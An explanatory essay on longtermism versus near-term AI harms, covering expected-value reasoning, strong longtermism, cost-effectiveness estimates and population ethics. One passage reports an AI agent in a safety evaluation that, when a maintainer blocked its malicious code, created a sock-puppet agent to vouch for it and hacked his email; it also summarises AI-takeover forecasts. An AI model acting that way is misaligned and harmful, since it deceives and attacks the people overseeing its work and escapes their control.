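# Longtermism and Near-Term Concerns in AI Safety: Should Future Flourishing Outweigh the Interests of People Alive Now?

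## What the disagreement is about

Longtermism is the view that people today should treat improving the long-term future as a key moral priority. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), the disagreement is over how much effort should go to the harms AI does to people today, and how much to the chance that a future system escapes human control and ends or ruins humanity's future. Charities, researchers and governments make this choice when they set their budgets, whether or not they have a theory about it. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a field split between an "AI-Ethics community", which works mostly on immediate impacts, and an "AI-Safety community", which worries about existential threats. The two argue on social media, at conferences and through public wagers.

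Suppose a foundation has one million dollars left to give this year, enough to fund only one of two applicants. The first wants to test today's chatbots for dangerous medical advice and get the worst failures fixed. The second wants to study how people could keep control of a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain.

The chatbot project deals with near-term concerns, the harms AI is doing now or will soon do to existing people, such as biased decisions, job loss, surveillance and bad advice. The control project aims to lower an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Under this definition, if eight billion people lived on in reasonable comfort under machines they could never overrule, that might well count as an existential catastrophe, even if nobody had died.

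A common way to compare the grants is by expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose the chatbot project would almost certainly save 50 lives, and the control project would cut the probability of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people alive by one in a hundred million. (These figures are invented, and nobody can measure a change in probability that small.) The control project then saves 80 lives in expectation, more than the chatbot project. If the true reduction is one in ten billion, it saves 0.8 of a life, far fewer than the chatbot project. But this calculation counts only people alive now. If the catastrophe would also prevent a thousand future people from existing for each person alive now, counting them raises the 0.8 to roughly 800.

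### Weak and strong longtermism

Most calls for long-term thinking, such as those about climate change, concern the next few decades or perhaps the next century. According to Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) in *Essays on Longtermism*, longtermists think that what we should do now may depend on effects thousands or even millions of years away. Calling the long-term future *a* key priority leaves room for others, so a foundation could accept longtermism in this sense and still split its money each year between the long-term future and other priorities.

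Strong longtermism leaves much less room. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defines it as the view that what matters most about our actions today is their effect on the far future. The paper separates an axiological form, which concerns how good our options are, from a deontic form, which concerns what we ought to do. The axiological form holds that, in the most important decisions people now face, every option that is close to best overall is also close to best for the far future and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. Someone could accept the axiological form and reject the deontic one. For example, the foundation's director might agree that the control project would do more good and still think it permissible, or even obligatory, to help the people that today's chatbots are hurting.

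The view is comparative, and Greaves and MacAskill do not claim that we can do little good for people now. Their benchmark is distributing insecticide-treated bednets against malaria, which saves a life for about $4,000 on average, so the foundation's $1 million would save about 250 people. This should concern both applicants in the example, because a donor who cares only about people alive now has no particular reason to spend the money on AI at all. Philosophers usually weigh the far future against global health and seldom consider AI ethics.

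### The date of a harm and the people it matters to

The phrase "near-term versus long-term" conflates when a harm would happen with whose interests make it matter. A harm can be near-term in one sense and long-term in the other, as a warning from November 2026 shows.

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, and he helped invent the now standard technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened a lecture series in Toronto by announcing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and control what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them, including the American president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the risk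 at "something like a coin flip" if development goes on as fast as possible. A few days later, in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he said the risk of takeover in the coming year alone was nearer 10% than 1%, and the chance of superintelligence in that year was perhaps one in three if nobody slows down.

Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during an AI takeover or soon after it. He told his audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. He also said that a takeover would end human self-determination even if everyone lived. None of this depends on a view about people in the far future. These estimates are one expert's judgement, and other experts reject them, but the distinction holds as long as such a catastrophe could happen soon.

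| | It matters because of people alive now | It matters because of people who may live later |
|---|---|---|
| **The harm comes within a few years** | A chatbot's bad advice injures a user. An AI takeover kills people now living. | The same takeover ends the human future or permanently narrows it. |
| **The harm comes a century or more from now** | Few cases: perhaps the hopes that people now living have for descendants, or for work that will outlast them. | A catastrophe in the 2300s kills people who are not yet born. |

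The takeover appears twice in the top row because there are two separate reasons to fear it, and a person can hold either without the other. Greaves and MacAskill let the far future begin at some surprisingly distant date, for which they suggest 100 years from the decision. By that measure Christiano is describing a near-future event. A strong longtermist would agree about the date and add that most of what is bad about the event lies in the centuries after it. (Taken literally, the definition of near-term concerns would cover a takeover in 2029 as well. By custom the phrase refers to the more ordinary harms in its list of examples, and it does so here.)

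The blogger Scott Alexander (2022) argued in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* that anyone under about fifty might die from AI, along with everyone they know. He thought that telling people this was a better way to make them care than first asking them to value remote descendants as highly as themselves. This argument also focuses objections on the most important question to settle, which is whether there is a high chance that we all die soon. Alexander relied on a forecast that gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. The appeal to self-interest is much stronger on Christiano's dates.

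MacAskill answered in the comments that this agreement is fragile. If AI progress slowed, people who had joined out of fear for their own lives would lose their reason to stay. Others might decide that aligned AI could benefit their own generation enough to justify the risk, and would then want to speed up AI development. People who fear a takeover for these two different reasons may therefore support the same grant this year but different policies later. MacAskill prefers to promote the weaker form of longtermism because he is more confident of it and thinks that, for now, both forms favor the same actions most of the time.

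The line between ordinary and catastrophic harms is also less clear than the names suggest. Many definitions of AI safety reserve the field for catastrophes, but *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against such a sharp boundary. One of Christiano's examples in Toronto shows the difficulty. Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reports that an agent running on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub during a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. When a human maintainer stood in its way, the agent created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the code, and it hacked the maintainer's email. This was a present harm to the maintainer, and Christiano saw it as early evidence of what a far more capable system might do when people get in its way.

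### Facts, values and budgets

The disagreement has a factual part, an evaluative part and a practical part, and the foundation's choice depends on all of them.

The factual part of the disagreement is about how likely an AI catastrophe is, how soon it might come, and how much anyone can do to prevent it. Many longtermists name AI as the leading source of existential risk this century. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that doubts about that risk may therefore weaken the broader case for longtermism and make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive as causes. How much a given doubt matters depends on which people a donor counts. In the invented example, a hundredfold cut in the probability reversed the choice of a donor who counted only people alive now, but a donor who also counted a thousand future people for each person alive now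 could accept the same cut and still fund the control project.

The donors differ on the evaluative part of the disagreement, which is about how much weight future people should have and whether merely possible people should have any. No forecast about AI could settle these questions. Greaves and MacAskill think the expected number of future people is vastly greater than a thousand for each person now alive. On a person-affecting view, however, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone, so creating a happy person is not in itself an improvement.

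The practical part of the disagreement is whether the concerns compete. They do in the example because it allows only one grant, but they may not elsewhere. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) finds a good deal of common ground in the technical work. Ethics researchers who want transparency and safety researchers who study interpretability (how a model works on the inside) are both trying to make opaque systems easier to understand, and both groups worry about how people can reliably supervise complex machines. The paper also records the charge that attention to existential risk diverts money and talent from people whom AI is already harming. This is a claim about how funders and politicians behave, and it could be true even if existential risk deserved all the attention it gets.

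People can easily answer an objection about one part of the disagreement with a reply about another. For example, a critic might say that an AI takeover is very unlikely, and someone might reply that future people matter as much as we do. Or a critic might say that regulators are neglecting biased software, and someone might reply that the probability of extinction is 10%. These replies may be true, but they don't address the objections.

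### The reasons people give

*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) offers evidence on which part people argue about in public. It studies conversations on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show that has had many prominent AI researchers and executives as guests. The study first appeared in December 2025, and a September 2026 revision covers episodes 1 to 493.

The researchers used three language models to read the transcripts. Two worked independently, and the third compared and merged their results. The models broke each argument into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones, and labelled each premise as factual, forecast, causal, definitional or evaluative. Then they paired each optimistic conclusion on a topic with each pessimistic one from a different speaker and asked whether one person could hold both. If not, they looked for the premises that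 clashed, and then for the root clashes, which don't depend on any earlier clash. Two human coders checked the final extractions and found one missing conclusion and nothing invented.

The models found 1,943 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI, of which 209 concerned existential risk: 87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Of the 9,182 pairs these formed, 7,526 disagreed. Causal premises made up 40.1% of the roots of disagreement, forecasts 25.7% and claims about present or past fact 19.0%, so almost 85% were factual. Evaluative premises made up 11.1% and definitions the rest. The evaluative premises include more than ethics. One of them, the investor Marc Andreessen's premise that extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof, is a standard of evidence. On employment, a near-term concern, far fewer pairs disagreed (869 of 2,358), mainly over whether earlier waves of automation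 are a good guide to this one.

A typical pair is the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Neither man thinks extinction would be acceptable, and the models traced their disagreement to three other sources. LeCun expects capabilities to grow gradually, so that engineers can add guardrails as they go, while Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves beyond anyone's control. LeCun also thinks that well-behaved AI systems could be used against rogue ones, and that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs. Yampolskiy replies to both points that an existential catastrophe allows no second try.

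These percentages should be read with caution. All 9,182 pairs come from fewer than 200 conclusions, so a guest who stated many conclusions is counted many times. In the first version of the study, more than 90% of moral premises were unstated, so the models had to infer most of what they recorded about values. The study also compares optimists and pessimists about existential risk, rather than longtermists and people with near-term concerns. People who disagree about how likely extinction is can have identical views about future generations. The method also works poorly on the practical part. The models judged that the economist Paul Krugman, who sees current automation as no different in kind from past shifts, disagreed with the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who thinks talk of aligning human-level AI distracts from problems like job displacement. But they found no premise on which the two clashed,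 because Krugman was talking about the pace of automation and Ng about which problems deserve attention.

Truong and colleagues also had the models compile a catalogue of the arguments on each side, and few of them concern the far future. Twelve speakers made the most frequent pessimistic argument, that a misaligned superintelligence would eliminate humanity. Two speakers argued that the end of all consciousness would destroy everything of value, and only one argued that AI might cut short a future that could have included settlements on Mars.

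## The argument from the number of future people

Hardly any of the podcast guests appealed to the far future, but the main philosophical argument for longtermism gets nearly all its force from it. Greaves and MacAskill circulated the argument as a working paper in 2021, and it became a chapter of the Oxford volume *Essays on Longtermism* in 2025. It supports axiological strong longtermism, the claim about how good our options are. Thornley, in *Summary*, a short digest of the paper, rests the claim on two premises, which lead to a conclusion:

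1. The expected number of future lives is vast.
2. Some things people can do now will predictably make the far future better.
3. So the best options open to us owe most of their value to their effects on the far future.

Both premises are about expected value, given what we know today. Nobody has to foresee what life will be like in the year 5000.

### Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published an early version of the argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which starts from the thought that stars are burning with nobody there to use their energy. Suppose that ten billion people could live around an average star. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars, so it could hold 10²³ people at a time. If each of them lives for about a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster means more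 than ten trillion fewer lives.

The loss would be much larger if minds could be simulated. Bostrom assumes that a very advanced civilization could get 10⁴² operations per second from one star, and uses 10¹⁷ as a typical estimate for a human brain. Each star could then run 10²⁵ minds, and a one-second delay would mean about 10²⁹ fewer lives.

Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian should put safety first, even though these numbers seem to be a reason for the fastest possible technological progress. If humanity could use the stars at a steady rate for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of the total value, and so would one extra percentage point of existential risk. Because galaxies last for several billion years, avoiding that extra risk would justify a longer delay, which Bostrom puts at "over 10 million years". A ten-year delay would be worth accepting if it lowered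 the risk by more than a millionth of a percentage point.

This comparison depends on how long the future could last, not on the number of lives lost per second, because delay and extinction forfeit the same kind of future. The calculation assumes that the lives would be worth living, that each counts in full however many others there are, and that later lives don't count for much less just for being later. Bostrom reaches a different balance between speed and safety for utilitarians who care only about people who will exist anyway.

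Later work mostly supports the ranking. In a chapter summary that appears in Tremlett (2025), *Summary thread*, the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes projects that reduce existential risk from projects that bring every later milestone forward by a year. The value of bringing milestones forward does not grow with the length of humanity's future, so these projects rarely compete with reducing existential risk. If such a project also brings forward humanity's end, its value is negative.

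### How many lives to expect

*The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) bases its estimate of future lives on a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, about a billion years from now. At ten billion lives per century, the ten million centuries until then would contain 10¹⁷ lives, and 0.1% of that is 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion. This is more than 10,000 future people for each person alive today, even though the calculation counts no lives for the other 99.9% of the probability.

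Greaves and MacAskill reach the same 10¹⁴ by another route, with humanity lasting a million years, in line with other mammal species. They also borrow estimates for larger futures from the researcher Toby Newberry:

| Where civilization lives | Future lives without digital minds | Future lives with digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| The Solar System | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| The Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |

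The large scenarios dominate any average across the table. If the starting estimate is ten billion lives per century for one million years, a 50% chance that there will be no future people halves the expected number. A 1% chance of a trillion lives per century for 100 million years multiplies it by about a hundred.

Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future lives is at least 10²⁴, or a trillion trillion. A one-in-a-thousand chance of settling the Solar System is enough to reach that figure, even without counting digital minds. They know of no scientific obstacle to space settlement or conscious machines and think it would be overconfident to rule either out. A reader might accept this and still feel uneasy that almost the whole total comes from the least familiar scenarios.

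Some also dispute the inference from a habitable planet to a large expected population, since humanity might be very unlikely to survive as long as the planet stays habitable. In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson cites the philosopher David Thorstad's argument against this inference but finds a published reply persuasive.

### Actions whose effects last

A vast future gives us no reason to do anything in particular unless we can affect it. The effects of most actions seem to spread and fade. Greaves and MacAskill call the worry that this is true of all actions "the washing-out hypothesis". They accept it for many decisions and look for exceptions.

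Greaves and colleagues explain the exceptions with a golf ball on a windy green. Gusts push the ball back and forth, so a nudge now has little effect on where it will be in an hour. If it falls into a hole, though, it stays there. Human extinction is like the hole, because our species would almost certainly not evolve again. Survival is also persistent, though less so. A person who slightly changes the odds of reaching one such state rather than another changes the expected value of everything that comes after.

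Greaves and MacAskill add two fallback options in case nothing we could fund today is good enough. A government could pay for research into what would help the far future, or it could invest the money and wait. They cite the £1,000 that Benjamin Franklin put into a fund for Boston in 1790, which had grown to almost $5 million by 1990. To refute the second premise on grounds of intractability, a critic has to show that no useful option exists now and that none is likely to appear later.

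### Lives per hundred dollars

Bednets, the benchmark for near-term work, save 0.025 lives per $100. Greaves and MacAskill treat this as a rough upper limit for near-term work, though they allow that more speculative work or work on farmed animals might do better.

For asteroids, they assume a 1-in-150-million chance that an undetected object more than 10 kilometers wide will hit the Earth in the next century. They also assume that such an impact has a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that early warning would reduce that chance by a twentieth. Finding all the remaining objects would then lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 300 billion, at a cost of up to $1.2 billion. If 10²⁴ future lives are at stake, this saves about 300,000 lives per $100 in expectation.

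The calculation for pandemics starts from a 1-in-22,000 risk of extinction over the century, an average of two published estimates. Spending $250 billion on health systems would reduce that risk by 1%, an absolute reduction of about 1 in 2.2 million. This gives roughly 200 million expected lives per $100.

Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no comparable data for AI. In surveys, experts had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from superintelligence at 1–10%, but they use 0.1% to be cautious. They estimate that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent at least 1% of these catastrophes. This would lower the risk by 1 in 100,000, which comes to a trillion lives per $100.

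The results depend heavily on the number of future lives. The last column shows how many future lives there would have to be for each kind of work to match bednets.

| | With 10¹⁴ future lives | With 10¹⁸ | With 10²⁴ | Future lives needed to match bednets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 | 90,000 trillion |
| Pandemic prevention | 0.018 | 180 | 200 million | 140 trillion |
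| AI safety and policy | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion | 25 billion |
| Bednets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | – |

If there are 10¹⁴ future lives, pandemic prevention does slightly worse than bednets, and asteroid detection does about a thousand times worse. On these figures, the case for both relies on the possibility of space settlement or digital minds.

An earlier version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, quoted in the critical essay *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress*, gave humanity a 1% chance of lasting a billion years. That makes 10¹⁵ expected lives even if nobody leaves the Earth, and pandemic prevention would then save about 0.18 lives per $100, seven times as many as bednets. The ranking would reverse if the chance were 0.1%, and I doubt anyone could tell that from 1%.

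 The essay objects that such assumptions are "tremendously easy to change on the fly", and here the objection has some force.

This objection has less force against the larger estimate. A one-in-a-trillion chance of settling the Solar System adds another 10¹⁵ expected lives, so a skeptic who argues against prioritizing pandemic prevention must either put the chance lower still or refuse to let such small chances decide the matter. The second answer is more plausible, and it is an objection to using expected value rather than to the forecast.

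The results also depend on inputs other than the number of future lives. Greaves and colleagues used an older estimate by the researcher Jason Matheny, in which a $20 billion asteroid deflection system would halve a one-in-a-million risk of an extinction-level impact. With the same 10¹⁴ future lives, the system would save one life per $400, or 0.25 lives per $100, ten times as many as bednets. The newer asteroid figure is about 9,000 times lower, mainly because it uses a far smaller risk of extinction.

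### Why the figures point to superintelligence

If the future holds 10¹⁴ lives, AI work is the only one of the three causes that still saves more lives per dollar than bednets, by a factor of 4,000. Greaves and MacAskill's claim that their argument survives without space settlement or digital minds therefore depends on the AI estimate, which has the least evidence behind it. They reply that the numbers would have to be extremely pessimistic to reverse the result. With 10¹⁴ lives, if the risk of catastrophe were 0.001% and a billion dollars removed 0.001% of that risk, AI work would save 0.001 lives per $100. They consider that combination unreasonable but admit that the issue is contentious.

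If the effect is proportional to spending, the foundation's $1 million would lower the risk by one in a hundred million, the same as the first invented figure for the control project. For a donor who counts only people alive now, bednets would save about three times as many lives as the control project. If the donor also counts 10¹⁴ future lives, the control project would save a million lives in expectation. The estimate dates from when the largest foundation in the field spent under $30 million a year on AI risk, and the next billion dollars may lower the risk by less once others have funded the best projects.

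Another reason to single out superintelligence is that an AI catastrophe might leave an enormous population living badly rather than cause extinction. This reason applies even to people who see no loss in unborn lives. Greaves and MacAskill describe an authoritarian government that builds superintelligence first, uses it to dominate the world, and suppresses every rebellion with AI police and soldiers. Its leader could then hand power to an AI successor with the same goals. The successor could copy itself indefinitely, so the regime might last as long as civilization does. The regime might also settle the stars, because most goals are easier to reach with more resources and workers.

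In that case, work on AI mainly changes how well future beings live, and hardly changes whether they exist. Someone who thinks the future will contain more misery than happiness therefore also has reason to support this work. But the argument doesn't cover every catastrophe. If an AI system killed everyone and had no experiences of its own, the result would amount to extinction. On some person-affecting views, futures that contain different people can't be compared at all, though Greaves and MacAskill reject those views as implausible. The figure of a trillion lives per $100 also depends on treating the catastrophe as equivalent to extinction, so a person who doesn't count unborn lives as a loss would need a different estimate.

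MacAskill has since put more weight on the quality of the future. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* gives an example in which humanity has an 80% chance of survival but would achieve only 10% of its potential value if it survived. Guaranteeing survival would multiply the expected value of the future by 1.25, while achieving full potential upon survival would multiply it by ten.

### How much the argument establishes

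Even someone who accepts all these figures might doubt that preventing extinction is the best way to add future lives. In *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2025) grant that good lives count equally whenever they occur, but question the assumption that humanity's numbers would recover after any smaller catastrophe. In standard economic models, the number of children people have depends on capital per worker, not on the size of the economy. If a war killed half of all people and destroyed half of all capital, each survivor would have as many children as before, and every later generation would be half as large as it would otherwise have been.

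By the same reasoning, saving a life with bednets and giving that person an average share of the world's capital would make every later generation larger in the same proportion, at a cost of about $45,000. Assuming 10²⁴ future lives, Alexandrie and Eden calculate that this would add 2.75 × 10¹¹ lives per $100, more than a thousand times the figure for pandemics and about a quarter of the figure for AI. They don't recommend the package, because the result requires the model to hold indefinitely. In a Malthusian model, where natural resources limit the population, the population does recover after a catastrophe that kills people but leaves resources intact.

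Their result does not refute strong longtermism, because nearly all the package's value would come from the far future. But it does weaken the inference from strong longtermism to working on extinction prevention. The bednet figure of 0.025 excludes long-run effects, and Greaves and MacAskill allow that bednets could be the best way to help the far future, though they think this is unlikely.

Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, limit the conclusion in other ways. They point out that the standard argument covers only a few technological risks and a few kinds of decision, such as how to spend a charitable budget or which career to choose. It also concerns the value of the next dollar, which could fall quickly as spending grows. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, the asteroid survey that NASA began in 1996 reduced the risk well over a thousand times more per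 dollar than the remaining detection work would. The argument might stop applying once the world spent, say, 2% of its income on reducing these risks.

### The premises and the objections to them

The conclusion doesn't follow from the two opening premises without further assumptions about value and risk. The full argument requires six premises, and each has its own critics.

| Premise | What a critic might say |
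|---|---|
| More good lives make an outcome better, and future lives will on average be good. | Creating a happy person is not an improvement, or the future will be bad on balance. |
| A benefit counts the same whenever it comes. | Later benefits count for less, or we may favor our own contemporaries. |
| The expected number of future lives is vast. | Later risks will probably end humanity long before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. |
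| Some present actions predictably change the far future for the better. | Their effects fade, or nobody can tell whether those effects are good or bad. |
| Expected value is the right guide even when the probabilities are tiny. | A tiny chance of an enormous good should not outweigh a large good that is certain. |
| The best far-future work does much more expected good per dollar than the best near-term work. | The estimates are guesses, or others have already funded the best projects. |

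Greaves and MacAskill think their argument doesn't need the first premise, because work on superintelligence could improve lives that will exist in any case. The argument must still count later benefits as much as earlier ones, since even a modest rate of pure time preference would defeat it. They think its weakest points are the cost-effectiveness figures, the difficulty of knowing our long-run effects, and the reliance on small probabilities. The deontic form of strong longtermism needs another premise connecting what would be best with what people ought to do.

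## Whether it is good that more people come to exist

In 1984 the British philosopher Derek Parfit asked his readers to compare peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of all people and one that kills everyone. He thought most people would see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit himself believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater", as quoted in Coghlan's *What's The Worst That Could Happen?*.

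With 8 billion people alive, the smaller war kills 7.92 billion and the larger one kills another 80 million. If only these deaths matter, the additional loss from extinction is about a hundredth of the loss from the smaller war. But suppose the survivors of the smaller war would rebuild, and the future would still hold the 10¹⁴ people of Greaves and MacAskill's lower estimate. The larger war then also prevents those lives. If each counts as much as a life cut short, the additional loss from extinction is more than 12,000 times the loss from the smaller war.

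A person can agree with Parfit about extinction without counting lives. According to Coghlan, Parfit's main reason was that extinction would end progress in moral philosophy, which he thought religion had held back. Coghlan would add science, art and much else. But philosophy might progress about as well in a future with ten billion people as in one with ten trillion, and the longtermist argument needs a value that keeps growing with the number of lives.

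Warren (2019), in *We're not great at thinking about the long-term consequences of catastrophes*, attributes the common answer to gut feelings that keep people from reflecting on the long term. That may be part of the explanation, but someone who has reflected at length could still give the common answer if they think that people who never exist lose nothing.

### Four kinds of view

A population axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better when the number of people differs between them. Greaves's *Population axiology* surveys the main theories. They assign each life a level of well-being, with zero as the threshold at which a life becomes worth living, and compare whole histories of the world rather than single moments.

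On the total view, the value of an outcome is the number of people who ever live multiplied by their average well-being. On the average view, it is only their average well-being. A critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount, α, from each person's well-being before adding the results, so an extra life improves the outcome only if its well-being is above α. Person-affecting views hold that creating a happy person is not in itself an improvement, but they have no common formula.

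| View | Extinction | Creating a happy life | Creating a miserable life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | A vast loss, if future lives would be good on the whole | Better | Worse |
| Average | A loss if later generations would raise the average of everyone who ever lives | Better only if the life is above that average | Worse, unless the average is lower still |
| Critical-level | A vast loss, if future lives would be above α on average | Better only if the life is above α | Worse |
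| Person-affecting | Bad for the people who die, but the absence of later generations is no further loss | Neither better nor worse | Worse on some versions, neutral on others |

These are claims about value, and even the total view doesn't imply that anyone has a duty to have children. A reason to create a happy person might be weak and easily outweighed. The total view also doesn't always favor a larger population today. In the talk *Extinction risk and population ethics*, Greaves (2016) found some reason for supporters of the total view to want fewer people now, because a smaller population might lower the risk of extinction. The view counts well-being equally no matter who has it, so the well-being of AI successors would count too, if they could have any.

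The average view supports human survival more than one might expect. Greaves and Ord (2017) point out in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* that living standards have risen over the centuries, so further generations at today's level would keep raising the average across all of history. But if everyone in the future has a welfare level of 80, the average can never pass 80, whether the future holds 10¹⁴ people or 10²⁴.

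### Harm to people who would not otherwise exist

Suppose a government must choose between two plans for bringing AI into the economy. Under the fast plan, companies automate most office work within five years and hand the water and power networks to AI systems that nobody has tested properly. Under the slow plan, the same changes take thirty years and the tests come first. The fast plan makes people richer for 150 years. Then those AI systems fail, and 100,000 people die in their forties.

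The choice of plan changes which jobs people take, which cities they move to, whom they meet and when they conceive. A child conceived a month later comes from a different egg and sperm and is a different person. After 150 years, perhaps nobody alive under the fast plan would have existed under the slow one. The 100,000 victims had lives well worth living until the failure, and their only alternative was never to exist. So the fast plan was not worse for them or for anyone else, yet choosing it seems wrong.

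This is the non-identity problem, which doesn't arise for every harm to future people. Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* describes a lazy technician who skips a check on a tank of buried nuclear waste. Two centuries later, the tank leaks, killing and injuring thousands of people. We can assume that the victims would have been born whether or not he checked the tank, so his laziness is worse for each of them. The government's plan has no such victims, because it reshapes a whole society and so changes who is born. McMahan's *Climate Change, War, and the Non-Identity Problem* considers how far the problem affects attempts to explain why causing climate change is wrong.

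The case is a serious problem for Parfit's (2017) Narrow Deontic Principle, on which an act cannot be wrong if it is worse for no one. The principle implies that the fast plan is not wrong, and that it would not be wrong for everyone now alive to choose to have no children and so end human history. Parfit thought the principle deeply mistaken, though not obviously so, since it is natural to doubt that anything could be bad if it is bad for no one. In a recorded talk, he defended what he called the No-Difference View, on which killing many future people or greatly lowering their quality of life is just as bad, and just as wrong, when it is worse for no one. He had once hoped that everybody would accept this view, but some people do not.

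The No-Difference View does not imply the total view. The two plans could lead to the same number of people, so the government's mistake may be only that it chose worse-off people over different, better-off ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* gives a smaller example of a woman who will have a child with a permanent handicap if she conceives now, but a different child without one if she waits a few months to recover from an illness. Someone can think that she should wait and also that she would do nothing regrettable by having no child at all.

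### The Repugnant Conclusion

The best-known objection to the total view is that it implies that for any population, however large and happy, some much larger population of people with lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. For example, 10 billion people at level 80 have a total well-being of 8 × 10¹¹, while 10¹⁵ people at level 0.01, whose lives are only just worth living, have a total of 10¹³. On the total view, the second world is better because it contains more than twelve times as much well-being.

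A supporter of another view can't simply shrug at this, because there is a route to the same conclusion that never mentions totals as a measure of value. Course notes from Pomona College (2021) lay it out with small numbers:

1. World A has 100 people at level 1.0.
2. World A+ has the same 100 people, as well off as before, and another 100 at level 0.4 who take nothing from anybody. It is hard to see how adding them could make things worse, since their lives are worth living.
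3. World B has 200 people at level 0.8. Compared with A+, its total is higher (160 against 140), its average is higher (0.8 against 0.7) and everyone is equal. So B is better than A+.
4. If B is better than A+, and A+ is no worse than A, then B is better than A (assuming that any two worlds can be compared).

Each round doubles the population and lowers well-being by a fifth. After 41 rounds, a population of 10 billion people at level 80 has become about 2 × 10²² people below level 0.01.

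The average view blocks the argument at step 2, because the extra people lower the average. But it also implies that adding people whose lives are worse than nothing can be better than adding people with good lives, which philosophers call the Sadistic Conclusion. Suppose a billion people have an average welfare level of 80. Adding 100 million people at level 60 lowers the average to about 78.2, while adding a million people at level −10 lowers it only to about 79.9.

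Critical-level views also avoid the original conclusion. With α set at 1, the crowded world has a very negative value. But 10¹⁵ people at level 1.01 would still be better than the 10 billion at level 80, which Parfit (2016) described as a weaker form of the Repugnant Conclusion. Raising α makes that easier to accept, because lives just above it are then fairly good, but it makes another result harder to accept. If α is 10, adding a hundred people at level 9 is worse than adding one person at level −10.

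A third escape is to cap the value of extra people, which would also stop figures like 10²⁴ from dominating every decision. Parfit (1984) tried this in *Reasons and Persons* while looking for what he called Theory X, which would solve the non-identity problem and avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. He let the quantity of happiness in any one period count only up to a limit. He could not accept a similar limit for suffering, because one more person in agony is just as bad however many others there are.

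Parfit then imagined an enormous number of extra people with lives far better than ours, except that one in every ten billion has a disease that makes life not worth living. If ten billion of them live in each of very many centuries, the good outweighs the bad in every century and the outcome is very good. If the same people live the same lives on many planets in a single century, the good reaches its limit for that century while the bad keeps growing, and the outcome is very bad. Parfit named this the Absurd Conclusion and could not believe it. A longtermist can object that any cap on the value of a future in space must apply either to happiness alone or to both happiness and misery, and that neither option looks acceptable.

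### The asymmetry

In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Neutrality is much less attractive when the extra person would suffer terribly. The usual position, which philosophers call the procreation asymmetry, is therefore that there is a strong moral reason not to create a life that would be worse than non-existence, but no reason to create a life just because it would be worth living (Frick 2014, *Making people happy, not making happy people*).

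Even the claim that adding a person is neutral is hard to state consistently. As Greaves explains, John Broome objected to the obvious reading, on which adding a person leaves the world exactly as good as it was. Suppose a couple could have a child with a wellbeing level of 5, or could instead give the same child a life at level 100. If each birth were exactly as good as no birth, the two births would be equally good, but the life at 100 is clearly better.

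One reply is that a world with the child and a world without the child are not comparable, so neither is better and they are not equally good. Some philosophers extend this to any two worlds that don't contain exactly the same people. They then can't call a future of bliss better than a future of torment if the two futures contain different people. Even if the birth of one extra person would turn everyone else's bliss into torment, they couldn't say that the birth made things worse.

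Another reply is to count only some people. Presentists count only those alive now, so for them the deaths of people 150 years later cannot count against any AI plan the government chooses. Necessitarians count only those who will exist whatever we choose. Suppose Ann will exist in any case, but Ben might not. In the first option, Ann has a welfare of 50 and Ben has 90. In the second, Ann has 51 and Ben has 1. In the third, Ann has 50 and Ben never exists. A necessitarian ignores Ben because he might not exist, and so prefers the second option. If the third option were unavailable, Ben would exist in either case, so a necessitarian would count him and prefer the first.

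Frick (2020) gives a more promising defense in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*. He thinks the trouble comes from treating well-being as something to produce as much of as possible. In his view, our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence. He compares this to promising. We have no reason to make promises just to keep them, but we do have a reason not to make a promise that we will have to break. Likewise, we have no reason to create people just to make them happy, but we do have a reason not to create someone whose life must go badly.

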